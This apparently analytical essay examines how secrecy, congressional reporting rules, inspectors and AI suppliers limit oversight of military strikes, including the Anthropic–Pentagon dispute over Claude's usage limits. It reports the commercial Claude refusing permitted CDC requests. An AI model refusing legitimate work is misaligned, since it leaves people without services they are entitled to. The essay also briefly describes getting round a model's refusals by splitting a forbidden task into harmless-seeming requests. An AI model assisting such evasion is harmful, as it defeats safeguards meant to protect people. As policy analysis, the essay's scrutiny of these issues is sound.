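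In the Miller Center excerpt, Deeks imagines the lawyers on the bin Laden operation having to judge AI tools that had helped find him. They could ask an analyst why he believed something, but it is harder to learn which factors affected an algorithm's output, and harder still to trace the data a contractor used to train it. She expects power to shift from lawyers to engineers as a result. Access to test reports alone would not reverse this, because many officials would not understand them.

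The report may also not exist. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed an imaginary AI programme through the Pentagon's rules for buying software. They found weak or missing direction on managing training data, tracing a model's behaviour to its sources, deciding when to retrain it and watching for declining performance, though supplementary guidance filled some of the gaps. They studied rules rather than real programmes, and a careful team may keep better records than the rules require, but a reviewer can't count on that.

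### Software that joins compartments

Software could also pass on information that secrecy prevents people from sharing. A program with access to both the target list and the secret programme's footage might detect civilians entering a building on the list. It could then send the commander a message to wait and call a particular office, without showing anyone the footage. That would be enough to delay the strike, and it would meet the tracking condition because a reason to hold fire would have reached somebody who could act on it.

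The warning would itself reveal to the commander that some programme was watching that street. A dishonest officer could nominate one address after another and use the warnings to map where the cameras were. Under the American classification order, a collection of facts can be secret even when none of them is secret alone, and software that searches for connections produces such collections all the time. It may infer that an agent exists from three reports that no person was cleared to read together.

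Sending the warnings only to one official with clearance for both compartments would reduce this risk. That person would have to be available day and night and have the power to stop a strike. Everyone else might treat the absence of a warning as proof that a target was safe to strike, when the program had only failed to find footage. Whoever ran the software, or broke into it, could see secrets that the compartments were meant to keep apart.

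### Reviewers cleared for the whole plan

Holloway's group proposed a standing panel of five to seven experienced officers, active or retired. They would serve for up to three years and keep their clearances current, so that nobody would have to vet them in a crisis. When planning began, several of them would review the plan without helping to write it. Odom thought an outside group of retired officers was "not a bad idea".

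Reviewers inside a secret operation need the underlying evidence as well as the briefing, and enough time to read it. They also need to speak directly to the authoriser, since planners relaying their objections could soften them. Where software proposes targets, at least one reviewer needs access to the model's test results and the ability to interpret them.

The panel would have suited the Iran rescue, which took months to plan, and a trusted lawyer from outside the original four could have done similar work on the Abbottabad raid. The panel would not have helped during the attack at Baghuz, which lasted 12 minutes, but it could have reviewed the strike cell's procedures in advance and asked how the cell would learn of other drones. A panel this small could not check a long target list either.

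Retired officers may also share the planners' assumptions, and their approval would then add little. Because the panel would only advise, leaders could ignore it or not call it at all, just as commanders left the civilian-harm team out of planning before Minab. Military lawyers who doubted the American strikes on suspected drug boats were reportedly sidelined too.

### Overseers with access to every compartment

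Another remedy is to give internal overseers a right of access that no compartment can block. According to Federation of American Scientists' *DoD* (2017), a 2017 Pentagon directive gave the department's senior intelligence oversight official "complete and unrestricted access" to information on intelligence work, including special access programmes. The directive also required heads of intelligence agencies to make their employees available and barred them from punishing people who reported what they reasonably believed to be improper.

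The directive covered intelligence activities, so it probably applied to the surveillance over Baghuz but not to the decision to bomb. The inspector general is the main internal overseer of strikes, but federal law allows the Secretary of Defense to stop an inspector general's inquiry that needs information on sensitive operational plans. The Secretary must give Congress the reasons, but may also be the official with the most to lose from the inquiry.

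An overseer with full access also has to know what to ask for. The inspector general's office learned of the Baghuz strike because Korsak, who did not belong to the task force, saw the footage and persisted. If the high-definition drone had also belonged to the task force, perhaps nobody outside the task force would have known there was anything to report. A complete register of secret programmes would help overseers look for themselves, but it would not show which programme holds a fact that another needs.

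An inspector general's review usually comes too late to stop a strike, but it can prevent the next one if someone acts on the findings. CIA officers complained to the inspector general that Task Force 9 had knowingly hit civilians in about ten incidents. A former task force officer told the Times that the inquiry found every strike legal. The report is top secret, and the inspector general's office declined to release or discuss it.

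## What legislatures and civilian leaders can see and stop

Elected politicians have more power over a chain of authority than any inspector does. Presidents and ministers can give the armed forces orders, and legislators can change the law or cut off funding. But they usually know much less than an inspector about what happens inside the chain.

Oversight can mean being informed about an operation, being able to question it or being able to stop it. These roughly match the tests of knowledge, capacity and authority. A senator is informed if somebody tells her that the operation exists. She can question it if she can ask for evidence, bring staff who understand it and expect an answer. She can stop it if her objection, alone or with the votes of others, ends it. A senator who learns of the strike on the wrongly listed building two days later is informed, but she may not be allowed to see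 the target folder, which she would need to question the strike, and she can't stop it because the missile has already landed.

### Leaders who depend on their subordinates for facts

The political scientist Peter Feaver, in *Armed Servants* (2003), treats civilian leaders as principals and the armed forces as their agents. A principal relies on an agent to do a job and usually also to report how it is going. In Feaver's terms, officers "work" when they do what civilians want and "shirk" when they follow their own preferences instead, even if they do so diligently. Their choice depends partly on how closely civilians watch them and whether civilians will punish them for shirking.

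In a simplified version of this idea, an officer who would gain g by shirking works instead if:

d × p > g

Here d is the chance that civilians find out about the shirking, and p is what the officer loses if punished. If the officer gains 10 by shirking and loses 100 if punished, the officer works as long as the chance of discovery is above 10%. A compartment that lowers this chance from 20% to 5% makes shirking worthwhile for this officer. The numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out the many officers who obey because they think they should.

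If The New York Times was right about Task Force 9, the unit's claims of self-defence fit this model, because they let it avoid review and few outsiders could check them. The running example does not fit, because nobody in it shirks. Agency theory assumes that the agent knows something the principal does not, which closer monitoring would reveal. With the compartments in place, a minister could get honest answers from both the target officer and the staff who hold the footage, but she would have to compare those answers to learn that the target is full of civilians.

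A minister can also fail to read reports the ministry already has. In September 2009, a German colonel in Kunduz, Afghanistan, called in an American air strike on two stolen fuel tankers. The strike killed dozens of civilians. The defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, at first denied that civilians had died, although a report by German military police pointed to civilian victims. Jung later said that he had agreed to pass the report to NATO without reading it. He resigned from the cabinet that November.

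Subordinates sometimes keep leaders ignorant to protect them. In the Iran-Contra affair, US officials secretly sold arms to Iran and sent some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. Admiral John Poindexter, who had been President Reagan's national security adviser, testified in 1987 that he had deliberately not told Reagan about the payments so that the president could deny knowing.

If the public blames ministers only for what they knew, a minister has a reason not to ask. Suppose the Secretary of Defense orders staff to compare secret footage with the target list, and they find 40 doubtful sites. The Secretary must now delay those strikes or answer for going ahead. Under a duty to seek out reasonably available information, which Miller described for commanders, the Secretary could also be blamed for not asking. But an outsider would first have to show that there was something to ask about,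 and secrecy makes this hard.

### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

The U.S. Code's *Special access programs* section requires the Secretary of Defense to report on these programmes by 1 March each year. The report goes to the defence committees, which are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers and the appropriators' defence subcommittees. It gives the total funding requested and, for each programme, a brief description, the main milestones and the costs. A separate report, due by 1 February, justifies each new programme and lists existing ones with a similar technology or mission. The Pentagon may not start a programme until 30 days after notifying the committees.

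If including information in a report would harm national security, the Secretary may leave it out and give it only to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee and subcommittee. That is at most 12 people in a Congress of 535 voting members. The Secretary must decide each case separately and give these leaders the reasons, but does not need anyone's consent.

These reports were designed to control spending. An appropriator can learn from them that a programme is late, or that two programmes are building the same sensor. But the reports would not show that one programme is filming a street where another part of the military plans a strike.

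Less formal access lists, called alternative compensatory control measures, protect some secrets. The U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures* section requires similar reports on programmes that use them, though the Secretary may start such a programme early if waiting would cause exceptionally grave damage. In December 2021, Congress added a broader rule that the Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence may not limit the defence committees' access to any classified programme within their jurisdiction. It is unclear how this rule fits with the Secretary's power, under the same section, to give some details only to the committees' leaders.

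A different rule in the U.S. Code covers individual operations and requires the Secretary to send the defence committees written notice of a "sensitive military operation" no later than 48 hours after it. The definition covers operations to kill or capture specific individuals, operations in defence of American or partner forces, and rescues from hostile foreign forces. The planned strike in the running example, on a building listed as a military storehouse, would probably fit none of these categories, so Congress might receive no notice of it.

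Whether Congress hears about an operation can depend on the details of the definition. Until December 2021, the definition excluded all operations in Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq. The Baghuz strike was in Syria in 2019, so this rule did not require notice of it. Today, a similar strike in defence of partner forces would require notice within 48 hours.

Covert action has stricter rules. It means activity to influence conditions abroad in which the government intends to hide its role, excluding traditional military activities. *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires the President to approve each covert action in a written "finding" that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the finding may be written up to 48 hours after the decision. A finding may not approve something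 that has already happened, as Reagan's December 1985 finding did for an arms shipment to Iran. It also may not authorise a breach of the Constitution or an American statute. The section does not mention international law, and the lawyers who advised on the bin Laden raid reportedly believed a president could violate it in a covert action.

The President must normally report the finding to both intelligence committees before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the President may tell only eight congressional leaders, but must give them written reasons for the restriction. After 180 days, the President must either inform the full committees or give reasons again. The other committee members must still receive a general description and be told that a restricted notice exists. If the President tells nobody beforehand, the law requires notice "in a timely fashion" but does not set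 a number of days.

| Subject | Who must be told | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special access programme | Defence committees, or only their leaders for some details | Every year, and 30 days before a new programme starts | Ask questions and refuse money |
| Sensitive military operation | Defence committees | Within 48 hours after it | Ask questions and try to prevent the next one |
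| Covert action | Intelligence committees, or eight leaders | Before it starts, with exceptions | Object in private and refuse further money |

None of these rules lets the people informed block a plan. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot overrule the executive by its own vote alone. It has to pass a law, which the President can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Refusing money is often more practical. Intelligence agencies, for example, may not spend on an activity for which Congress has denied funds. But most budget decisions come once a year, and a congressional leader who learns of a bad plan from a restricted notice may not be allowed to tell colleagues why they should vote against the money.

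### Reports that nobody could put together

On 4 October 2017, militants in Niger ambushed eleven American soldiers and their Nigerien partners, killing four of the Americans. Several senior senators said they had known little about American troops there. Senator Kaine accused the military of hiding the true nature of the mission. The Pentagon later produced a classified 6,000-page report, but the public summary was eight pages long.

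The executive had told different committees about different parts of what it was doing in Niger. Some parts were programmes to train and equip local forces, and others were probably secret special operations. Hathaway, Kuehne and colleagues argue in *Congressional Oversight of Modern Warfare* that this was a bigger problem than concealment. A former congressional aide said that everything "was notified in pieces" and that nobody could put the pieces together.

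The aide pieced this together from public reports, so it is an informed guess about what the notices contained. Hathaway and colleagues also suggest that the soldiers might have lived if oversight had been less divided. That is speculative, because even a committee with a full list of American programmes in Niger would not have known about a particular patrol. Their evidence better supports the narrower claim that Congress made decisions about the mission without knowing everything the United States was doing in Niger.

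Congress created much of this division. Most new reporting duties are in the annual defence act, because it is one of the few bills that pass every year. The Armed Services committees write that act and direct the reports to themselves. Republican senators cannot sit on both the Armed Services and Foreign Relations committees. Committees compete for information, and some have lobbied the executive to keep it from other committees. According to one aide, agencies have used friendly committee members as advocates in disputes with other agencies.

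Compartments then prevent members from filling the gaps informally. Members of Congress can see classified information because of their office, but not automatically compartmented material, and in practice the executive decides who needs to know. After the United States killed the Iranian general Qassim Soleimani in January 2020, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee discussed how to respond to Iranian retaliation. Senator Kaine sat on both that committee and Armed Services, and according to an aide, Kaine had learned something critical in Armed Services briefings that he could not share. Both chambers eventually voted to restrict the use of force against Iran, but President Trump vetoed the resolution and the Senate failed to override him. Better information might have improved the debate, but it would not have produced enough votes to override the veto.

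Disclosure rules can also prevent an aide from telling a member of Congress something relevant. One aide remembered information from an earlier job that was relevant to his new boss's work, but he was not allowed to disclose it or even to say that there was something the boss needed to know.

Hathaway and colleagues reject merging the committees, because no committee would give up its powers and the combined one would be too large or too busy. They propose that committee leaders sit on one another's committees without a vote, that committees hold more joint briefings, and that members may share secrets with colleagues in defined circumstances. They would also create a congressional version of the President's National Security Council, where committee leaders and their staffs could exchange information without gaining power over one another's subjects.

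Joint briefings have worked before. A former aide recalled that after the raid on bin Laden, members of Congress could follow the story from the intelligence through the targeting to the operation. The usual objection is that more recipients mean more leaks. The same aide called this overblown and said the known leakers were mostly on other committees, although congressional staff have an interest in saying so. The proposed council would also concentrate knowledge in a few leaders who are already short of time. They might be too busy to compare the reports, just as a commander with a long target list might be too busy to check each target.

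### Opaque software inside secret decisions

AI makes it harder for Congress to question the decisions it does hear about. *The Double Black Box*, by Ashley Deeks in Just Security, describes two layers of secrecy. Classification hides national security decisions from outsiders, and the AI systems used in those decisions can produce recommendations that even their users cannot fully explain. An overseer with access to classified information may therefore still be unable to find out why a system made a recommendation.

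Deeks wants Congress to regulate high-risk national security AI through a law modelled on the covert-action rules, or at least to require reports. She suggests a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent expert staff, and an executive-branch process for reviewing risky systems. Since no single body can do all the checking, she would also rely on allies, American states and technology companies, which may know about secret systems or control something the government needs.

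Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, welcomes more reporting but doubts that the existing reporting models fit AI. A covert action or a cyberattack is a separate event to report, but battlefield software may run all day, so Congress would have to decide which of its outputs to count as reportable. Patel also asks whether legislators would need the training data, case studies or simulations, and whether their staff could evaluate them.

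The scale of the Iran war makes this objection serious. Suppose the law required a notice for every target that software proposed, and there were 1,000 on the first day. If ten committee aides split the notices and spent 15 minutes on each, every aide would need 25 hours to read one day's worth, and most of the notices would look alike. A duty to report only changes would be more manageable. The Pentagon could notify Congress when it gives a system a new task or finds that the system makes more mistakes than expected. The committees would then learn about the process that produces targets, but not about individual false records.

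Patel doubts that companies will act as a check, because they sell these systems and often warn against regulation. She would rather strengthen offices inside government by setting minimum staff numbers and having them report directly to Congress. She also wants agencies to release unclassified summaries of their AI inventories. She cites as a precedent the secret court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance. Congress required the government to review the court's important opinions for release, and the public has learned from the redacted versions how some programmes work. But a legal opinion can often be published without its secret facts, while an account of a targeting model's mistakes is harder to redact because the mistakes are what an enemy would want to know about.

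### AI in the annual defence acts

Congress already requires the Pentagon to report on some aspects of military AI. Under the defence act for fiscal 2024, the Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing its directive on autonomous weapons. If it has revised the directive in 2026 without announcing it, the committees should know, even though the public does not. The act for fiscal 2025 added regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, added a requirement to report waivers from the directive.

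These duties concern weapons, and the directive does not cover autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. The Pentagon could therefore give Maven a larger part in choosing targets without having to send any of these notices. A strike based on Maven's recommendation might also fall outside the rule on sensitive military operations.

The House version of the 2027 act would create a programme to identify, track and correct AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. How useful the programme is for oversight would depend on whether Congress sees the results and what counts as an incident. If only malfunctions count, the Minab strike might not qualify, because Maven seems to have displayed the false record correctly.

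Congress also promotes the technology it is supposed to check. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the Senate version would direct the Pentagon to deploy agentic AI (software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) throughout the department. It would also authorise a separate command for autonomous systems. The same draft includes the requirement that personnel actually exercise human judgement, which the Arms Control Association reported.

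The House passed its bill on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206, but none of this was law yet. The Senate had failed on 14 July to open debate on its own version, and both chambers still had to agree on one text and send it to the President. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) was still urging Congress to add stronger AI rules to the act.

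### Access to the boat strikes

Reporting rules work best when the executive wants to cooperate. Since September 2025, American forces have attacked boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, killing people whom the administration accuses of smuggling drugs. Just Security's *The Caribbean Strikes and the Collapse of Legal Oversight in U.S. Military Operations* (2025) counted at least 37 deaths in the first nine strikes, and the toll passed 100 before the end of that year. The article does not link the strikes to AI, but they show how access to information can shrink even when an operation is public knowledge.

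Normally, the regional command writes a plan, and senior lawyers from the White House, the Pentagon, the State and Justice departments and the intelligence agencies review it together. Reports suggested that military and Pentagon lawyers had no meaningful part in reviewing the boat strikes. Two former government lawyers who wrote about the strikes say they do not know who took part. So many other former government lawyers consider the strikes illegal that the two infer the review process failed. But the lawyers may have been consulted and overruled, or some may have agreed with the policy.

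Just Security adds that lawyers had reasons to keep quiet. In February 2025, Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. An executive order that month made the President's and the Attorney General's legal opinions binding on executive employees. Just Security argues that the order silences dissent. Its text forbids employees to present a contrary view as the position of the United States, which leaves some room for private advice. But a lawyer who has just seen superiors dismissed may be reluctant to disagree even in private.

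Congress then had trouble reaching the people who knew about the strikes. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the military had asked officials working on Latin American operations to sign non-disclosure agreements, even though they were already required to protect classified information. A Pentagon memo that month required staff to get approval from its legislative affairs office before official contact with Congress. On 29 October, officials briefed Republican senators on the strikes without inviting Democrats. House members of both parties got a briefing the next day, but some complained that the Pentagon had withdrawn the lawyers who were due to attend, so members could not put legal questions to the people best able to answer them.

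The administration says that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels, that its lawyers found the strikes lawful and that it has briefed Congress repeatedly. It later let some legislators read the Justice Department's classified opinion. The Pentagon said the memo was meant to make its answers more accurate and did not change what Congress receives. A central office can prevent contradictory answers, but under the memo, an officer who wants to raise doubts with a committee in an official capacity needs permission from the leaders whose policy the officer is questioning. Federal law still protects a service member's right to contact a member of Congress as an individual.

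Congress could not stop the strikes either. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally requires the President to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves them. The administration argued that the limit did not apply because the strikes put no American troops in danger. Hathaway and colleagues had warned years earlier that the law was poorly suited to drones and special operations. In October 2025, the Senate voted 51 to 48 to reject a resolution against the strikes.

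Legislators had more success when they asked only for evidence. The defence act for fiscal 2026 withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon gave the Armed Services committees unedited video of the strikes. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds more such travel restrictions in the Senate's draft for the following year, and senators have tried the same method to get the Minab report. These restrictions can make an official hand over evidence, but they do not oblige anyone to stop the activity.

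### Parliaments in Britain and Germany

The British government can use force without a vote in Parliament. By convention, the House of Commons should have a chance to debate before troops go into action, except in an emergency. In August 2013 the Commons voted by 285 to 272 against a motion on military action in Syria, and Prime Minister David Cameron dropped the plan. But in April 2018 Theresa May's government joined air strikes on Syria without asking for a vote.

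British legislators may also see less than American ones. The Intelligence and Security Committee can examine the intelligence agencies' secret work, but ministers can withhold some information. After a Royal Air Force drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria in 2015, the committee investigated and complained that the government had withheld key documents. No parliamentary committee regularly oversees the special forces, because governments refuse to comment on them. The Commons can sometimes stop a campaign it has heard about, but it is therefore unlikely to learn about a secret raid.

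The German parliament, the Bundestag, has more power to stop a mission. The Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that armed deployments abroad need its consent, and a 2005 law allows it to withdraw that consent. In an emergency the government may act first and seek its consent afterwards. The court decided in 2015 that if a mission ends before the Bundestag can vote, as a short secret rescue could, the government only has to report on it.

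The Bundestag approves missions rather than targets, and the Kunduz strike took place during a mission it had approved. Its defence committee then investigated the strike as a formal committee of inquiry. A quarter of the committee's members can force such an inquiry, so the governing parties need more than a majority to block one. In the US Senate, the Democrats who were left out of the briefing on the boat strikes had no comparable right.

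## Software companies as a link in the chain

A company that supplies AI to the armed forces can refuse to supply a model, or supply one that declines certain tasks, but it usually cannot see how the military uses a model it has supplied. The Bundestag, which unlike the company is elected, has a similar kind of influence because it can stop a German mission without seeing the targets.

The company determines much of a model's behaviour before any soldier uses it. It chooses the training data, teaches the model which requests to refuse, and decides how the model responds when a user does not specify. These choices affect every operation that uses the model. But the company does not approve strikes and is not held responsible for them. Palantir denied responsibility for the faulty data behind the Minab strike, and the state is legally responsible for what its forces do.

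### Limits by contract, training and settings

A company can limit military use of its model through the contract, the model's training, or the technical settings of the service around the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sued the Pentagon in 2026, and the case made public many details of the company's limits. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how those limits worked in Claude Gov, the version for national security customers.

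| Kind of limit | How it worked in Claude Gov | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Users agreed not to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | The Pentagon and its contractors. Anthropic could not see their prompts |
| Training | The model responded to requests as Anthropic had trained it to | Anthropic before delivery, then the Pentagon and cloud companies, which tested each new model |
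| Service settings | A monitor gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything | Presumably those who ran the system for the government. Anthropic could not see the scores |

A contract term is easy to read, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing this one. Limits set by training don't depend on the customer's cooperation, but they are harder to verify because a model may respond differently to prompts that testers didn't try. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) also questions whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to check companies' proprietary systems.

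Anthropic could not alter a model or shut it down after delivering it. To change the model's behaviour, the company had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon would test before using.

### From the contract to the ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

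That autumn, the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its GenAI.mil platform and asked for a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible.

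On 3 January 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, reportedly with help from Claude. The Standard's *US court sides with Pentagon in Anthropic AI ban* says an Anthropic executive questioned Palantir's use of Claude in the operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said the questioning "led to alarm" that Anthropic might disable its software.

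Nobody has established publicly what the executive meant. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record to show whether the concern was about reliability, law or morality. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use, and Michael wrote in his own memo that the contract clearly permitted it. However, the law firm Steptoe writes in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) that the government's evidence showed Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms.

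On 9 January, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Claude both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

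Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that the technology could not safely and reliably support some uses. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The government's response and the two rulings

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with it. The Iran war began the next day, and the military kept using Claude, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

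Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March under two laws. A day later, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because each law had its own route for a challenge.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The law in that case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, and Lin found no sign that Anthropic would do so. She held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

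In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation during the war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026).

This second law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work as it should. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the majority held that training Claude to refuse tasks was manipulation, even if done with "noble intentions". The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

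The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought it enough that the company trained the model and could supply new versions. It also relied on a 2025 episode in which the commercial version of Claude refused requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a problem Anthropic helped to resolve.

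Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to a rehearing. By late November, the court had not announced a decision, and the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remained in force. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

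### What other laboratories accepted

The Pentagon turned quickly to Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI signed an agreement on the day of the ban, xAI signed in February, and Google and Microsoft followed a few months later. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns and would never hold a veto over the department.

His January order suggests that these agreements allow any lawful use, but a company may still have negotiated technical safeguards. OpenAI reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" with the Pentagon. Amodei called it "safety theater" in an internal memo, according to the news site The Information. He was writing about a rival hours after the government had cut ties with his own company, so his remark is weak evidence of what the safeguard could do.

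The two kinds of contract differ partly in who interprets the limit. Anthropic's terms could forbid a lawful use, whereas an "any lawful use" clause limits use only by the law as the government's own lawyers understand it. A supplier that had accepted such a clause could object that helping with something like the boat strikes was unlawful, but the government would probably reply that its lawyers had approved it.

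### Whether a company should be able to refuse

The government's argument starts from democratic authority, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. MeriTalk reported in April that Todd Blanche, then acting Attorney General, said operational control belongs to the President and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that commanders face uncertainty if the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses. People could die if a model refused a request during a rescue.

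This would be a strong objection to a supplier that could switch off its model during an operation, but Anthropic could not do that. Refusing to supply its model for certain uses also did not give Anthropic command of the military. Its bans were written down in advance, so the Pentagon could plan around them or buy a different model.

One piece of evidence supports the government's talk of a veto. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to seek an exception to one of the bans. An executive who took such a call would become a link in the chain, with authority over an urgent operation and perhaps very little knowledge of it. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage policies. Still, the Pentagon had good reason to reject such an arrangement.

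The argument for Anthropic starts with what a supplier knows about its product. Amodei said the company based its limits on its understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A commander knows more about war, but may not know when a model is likely to fail. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that no company could keep a safety commitment "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

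A supplier's refusal might also be a rare outside check on a secret chain. If software replaces many of the soldiers and officials who could refuse an unlawful order, the people who build it are among the few whose cooperation a leader still needs. But one company's refusal has little effect if a competitor signs a contract the same day. Companies also want government contracts, and a firm's list of forbidden uses may leave out the most dangerous ones. Anthropic's two bans would probably not have applied to the Minab strike, because people approved the target.

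Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, bans on these uses would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, and the dispute was mainly about who sets the limits.

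### Terms that the supplier cannot check

Both arguments assume that a supplier's terms affect what happens inside an operation. Suppose the software that proposed the wrongly listed building runs on a model whose contract forbids lethal autonomous warfare. The commander approves a long list at a few seconds per target, and the system sends the launch orders automatically. The company might call this autonomous warfare with a person pressing a button, while the Pentagon might call it human approval. The disagreement would never come up, because the company would not know the list existed.

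A Top Secret clearance would not help, because the company would still need access to the compartment. If a newspaper later revealed the strike, the company would struggle to prove a breach because it could not see the evidence.

A company can train a model to observe limits even in a compartment that the company cannot enter, but the model has only the information that its users and data sources give it. A request to rank 50 buildings by military value looks the same whether officers will study the ranking for a week or a program will use it to open fire. A commander can get around a model's refusals by dividing a forbidden task into requests that each seem harmless, as he could with a lawyer or a launch crew.

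This weakens the government's case, because a supplier that can't see or stop an operation has no veto over it. It also weakens the idea of the supplier as an outside check, since the supplier's terms hold only if the customer keeps its word or an insider reports a breach. The supplier still has power before the model is used, when it decides how to train it and whether to sell it. On the three tests, the supplier knows the model and has authority over the sale, but it lacks knowledge of the operation and authority over the strike.

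A software company in this position can learn more only by asking. After the Venezuela raid, an Anthropic executive apparently asked, and the Pentagon cited the question as grounds for distrusting the company, which gives other suppliers a reason to keep quiet.

### Replaceable models and state-held limits

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose a design that would let armed forces use commercial models without depending on any one supplier. They define decision sovereignty as the state's control over six things:

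- which AI outputs may inform which operations
- which model or reviewer handles each task
- when to change a model, keep it as it is or restore an earlier version
- what the system refuses and when it refers a case to someone more senior
- the logs that investigators need
- final approval of any action

Suppliers can weaken human control of military AI without meaning harm. They can build restrictions into a model, change it in an update, withdraw it or fail to explain its refusals. Staff may also gradually adjust their expectations to what a convenient product allows.

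Wei and Shu would therefore place each commercial model inside a state-owned structure. One layer records where data came from and how reliable it is. The models produce analysis in a common format, so the state can replace one without rebuilding everything around it. State-run software applies the limits and sends doubtful cases to human reviewers. No model output can start an attack by itself, and the system logs which model and version it used. Wei and Shu would have buyers test whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or withdrew.

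In the running example, the record of sources could show the target officer how old the storehouse entry is. That would be an improvement if somebody acted on it. But the proposal is conceptual, and Wei and Shu have not tested it. They also withhold the inner workings of their framework as proprietary, although they want states to be able to audit the systems they buy.

Replacing a model is also harder than the design implies. A new model makes different mistakes, so staff must repeat their testing and learn when to doubt it. In March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which suggests that Claude was not easy to replace quickly.

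The proposal also treats the state as a single decision-maker. State-owned software would not have the footage of civilians unless somebody gave it access to the special access programme. Without that access, the commander would still approve a strike on a storehouse. Giving the government control of every limit would also remove any outside check a supplier provides. A leader who wanted the system to accept weaker evidence would need only the officials who run it to cooperate.

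## Designs that keep control when authority is divided

State-owned software can enforce the limits a government sets, but someone still has to make sure the right official has the right facts and enough time to use them. Some designs let one person see more or add a second person. Others slow the decision chain, fix limits in advance or keep records for inspectors. Most of these designs help meet one or two of the three tests.

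### One authoriser who may see everything decisive

In the simplest design, one named person authorises each strike and is cleared for every compartment holding a fact that could change the decision. The authoriser already has the power to stop the strike, and the clearances give them access to the relevant information. In the running example, the commander could then see both the target list and the footage of civilians.

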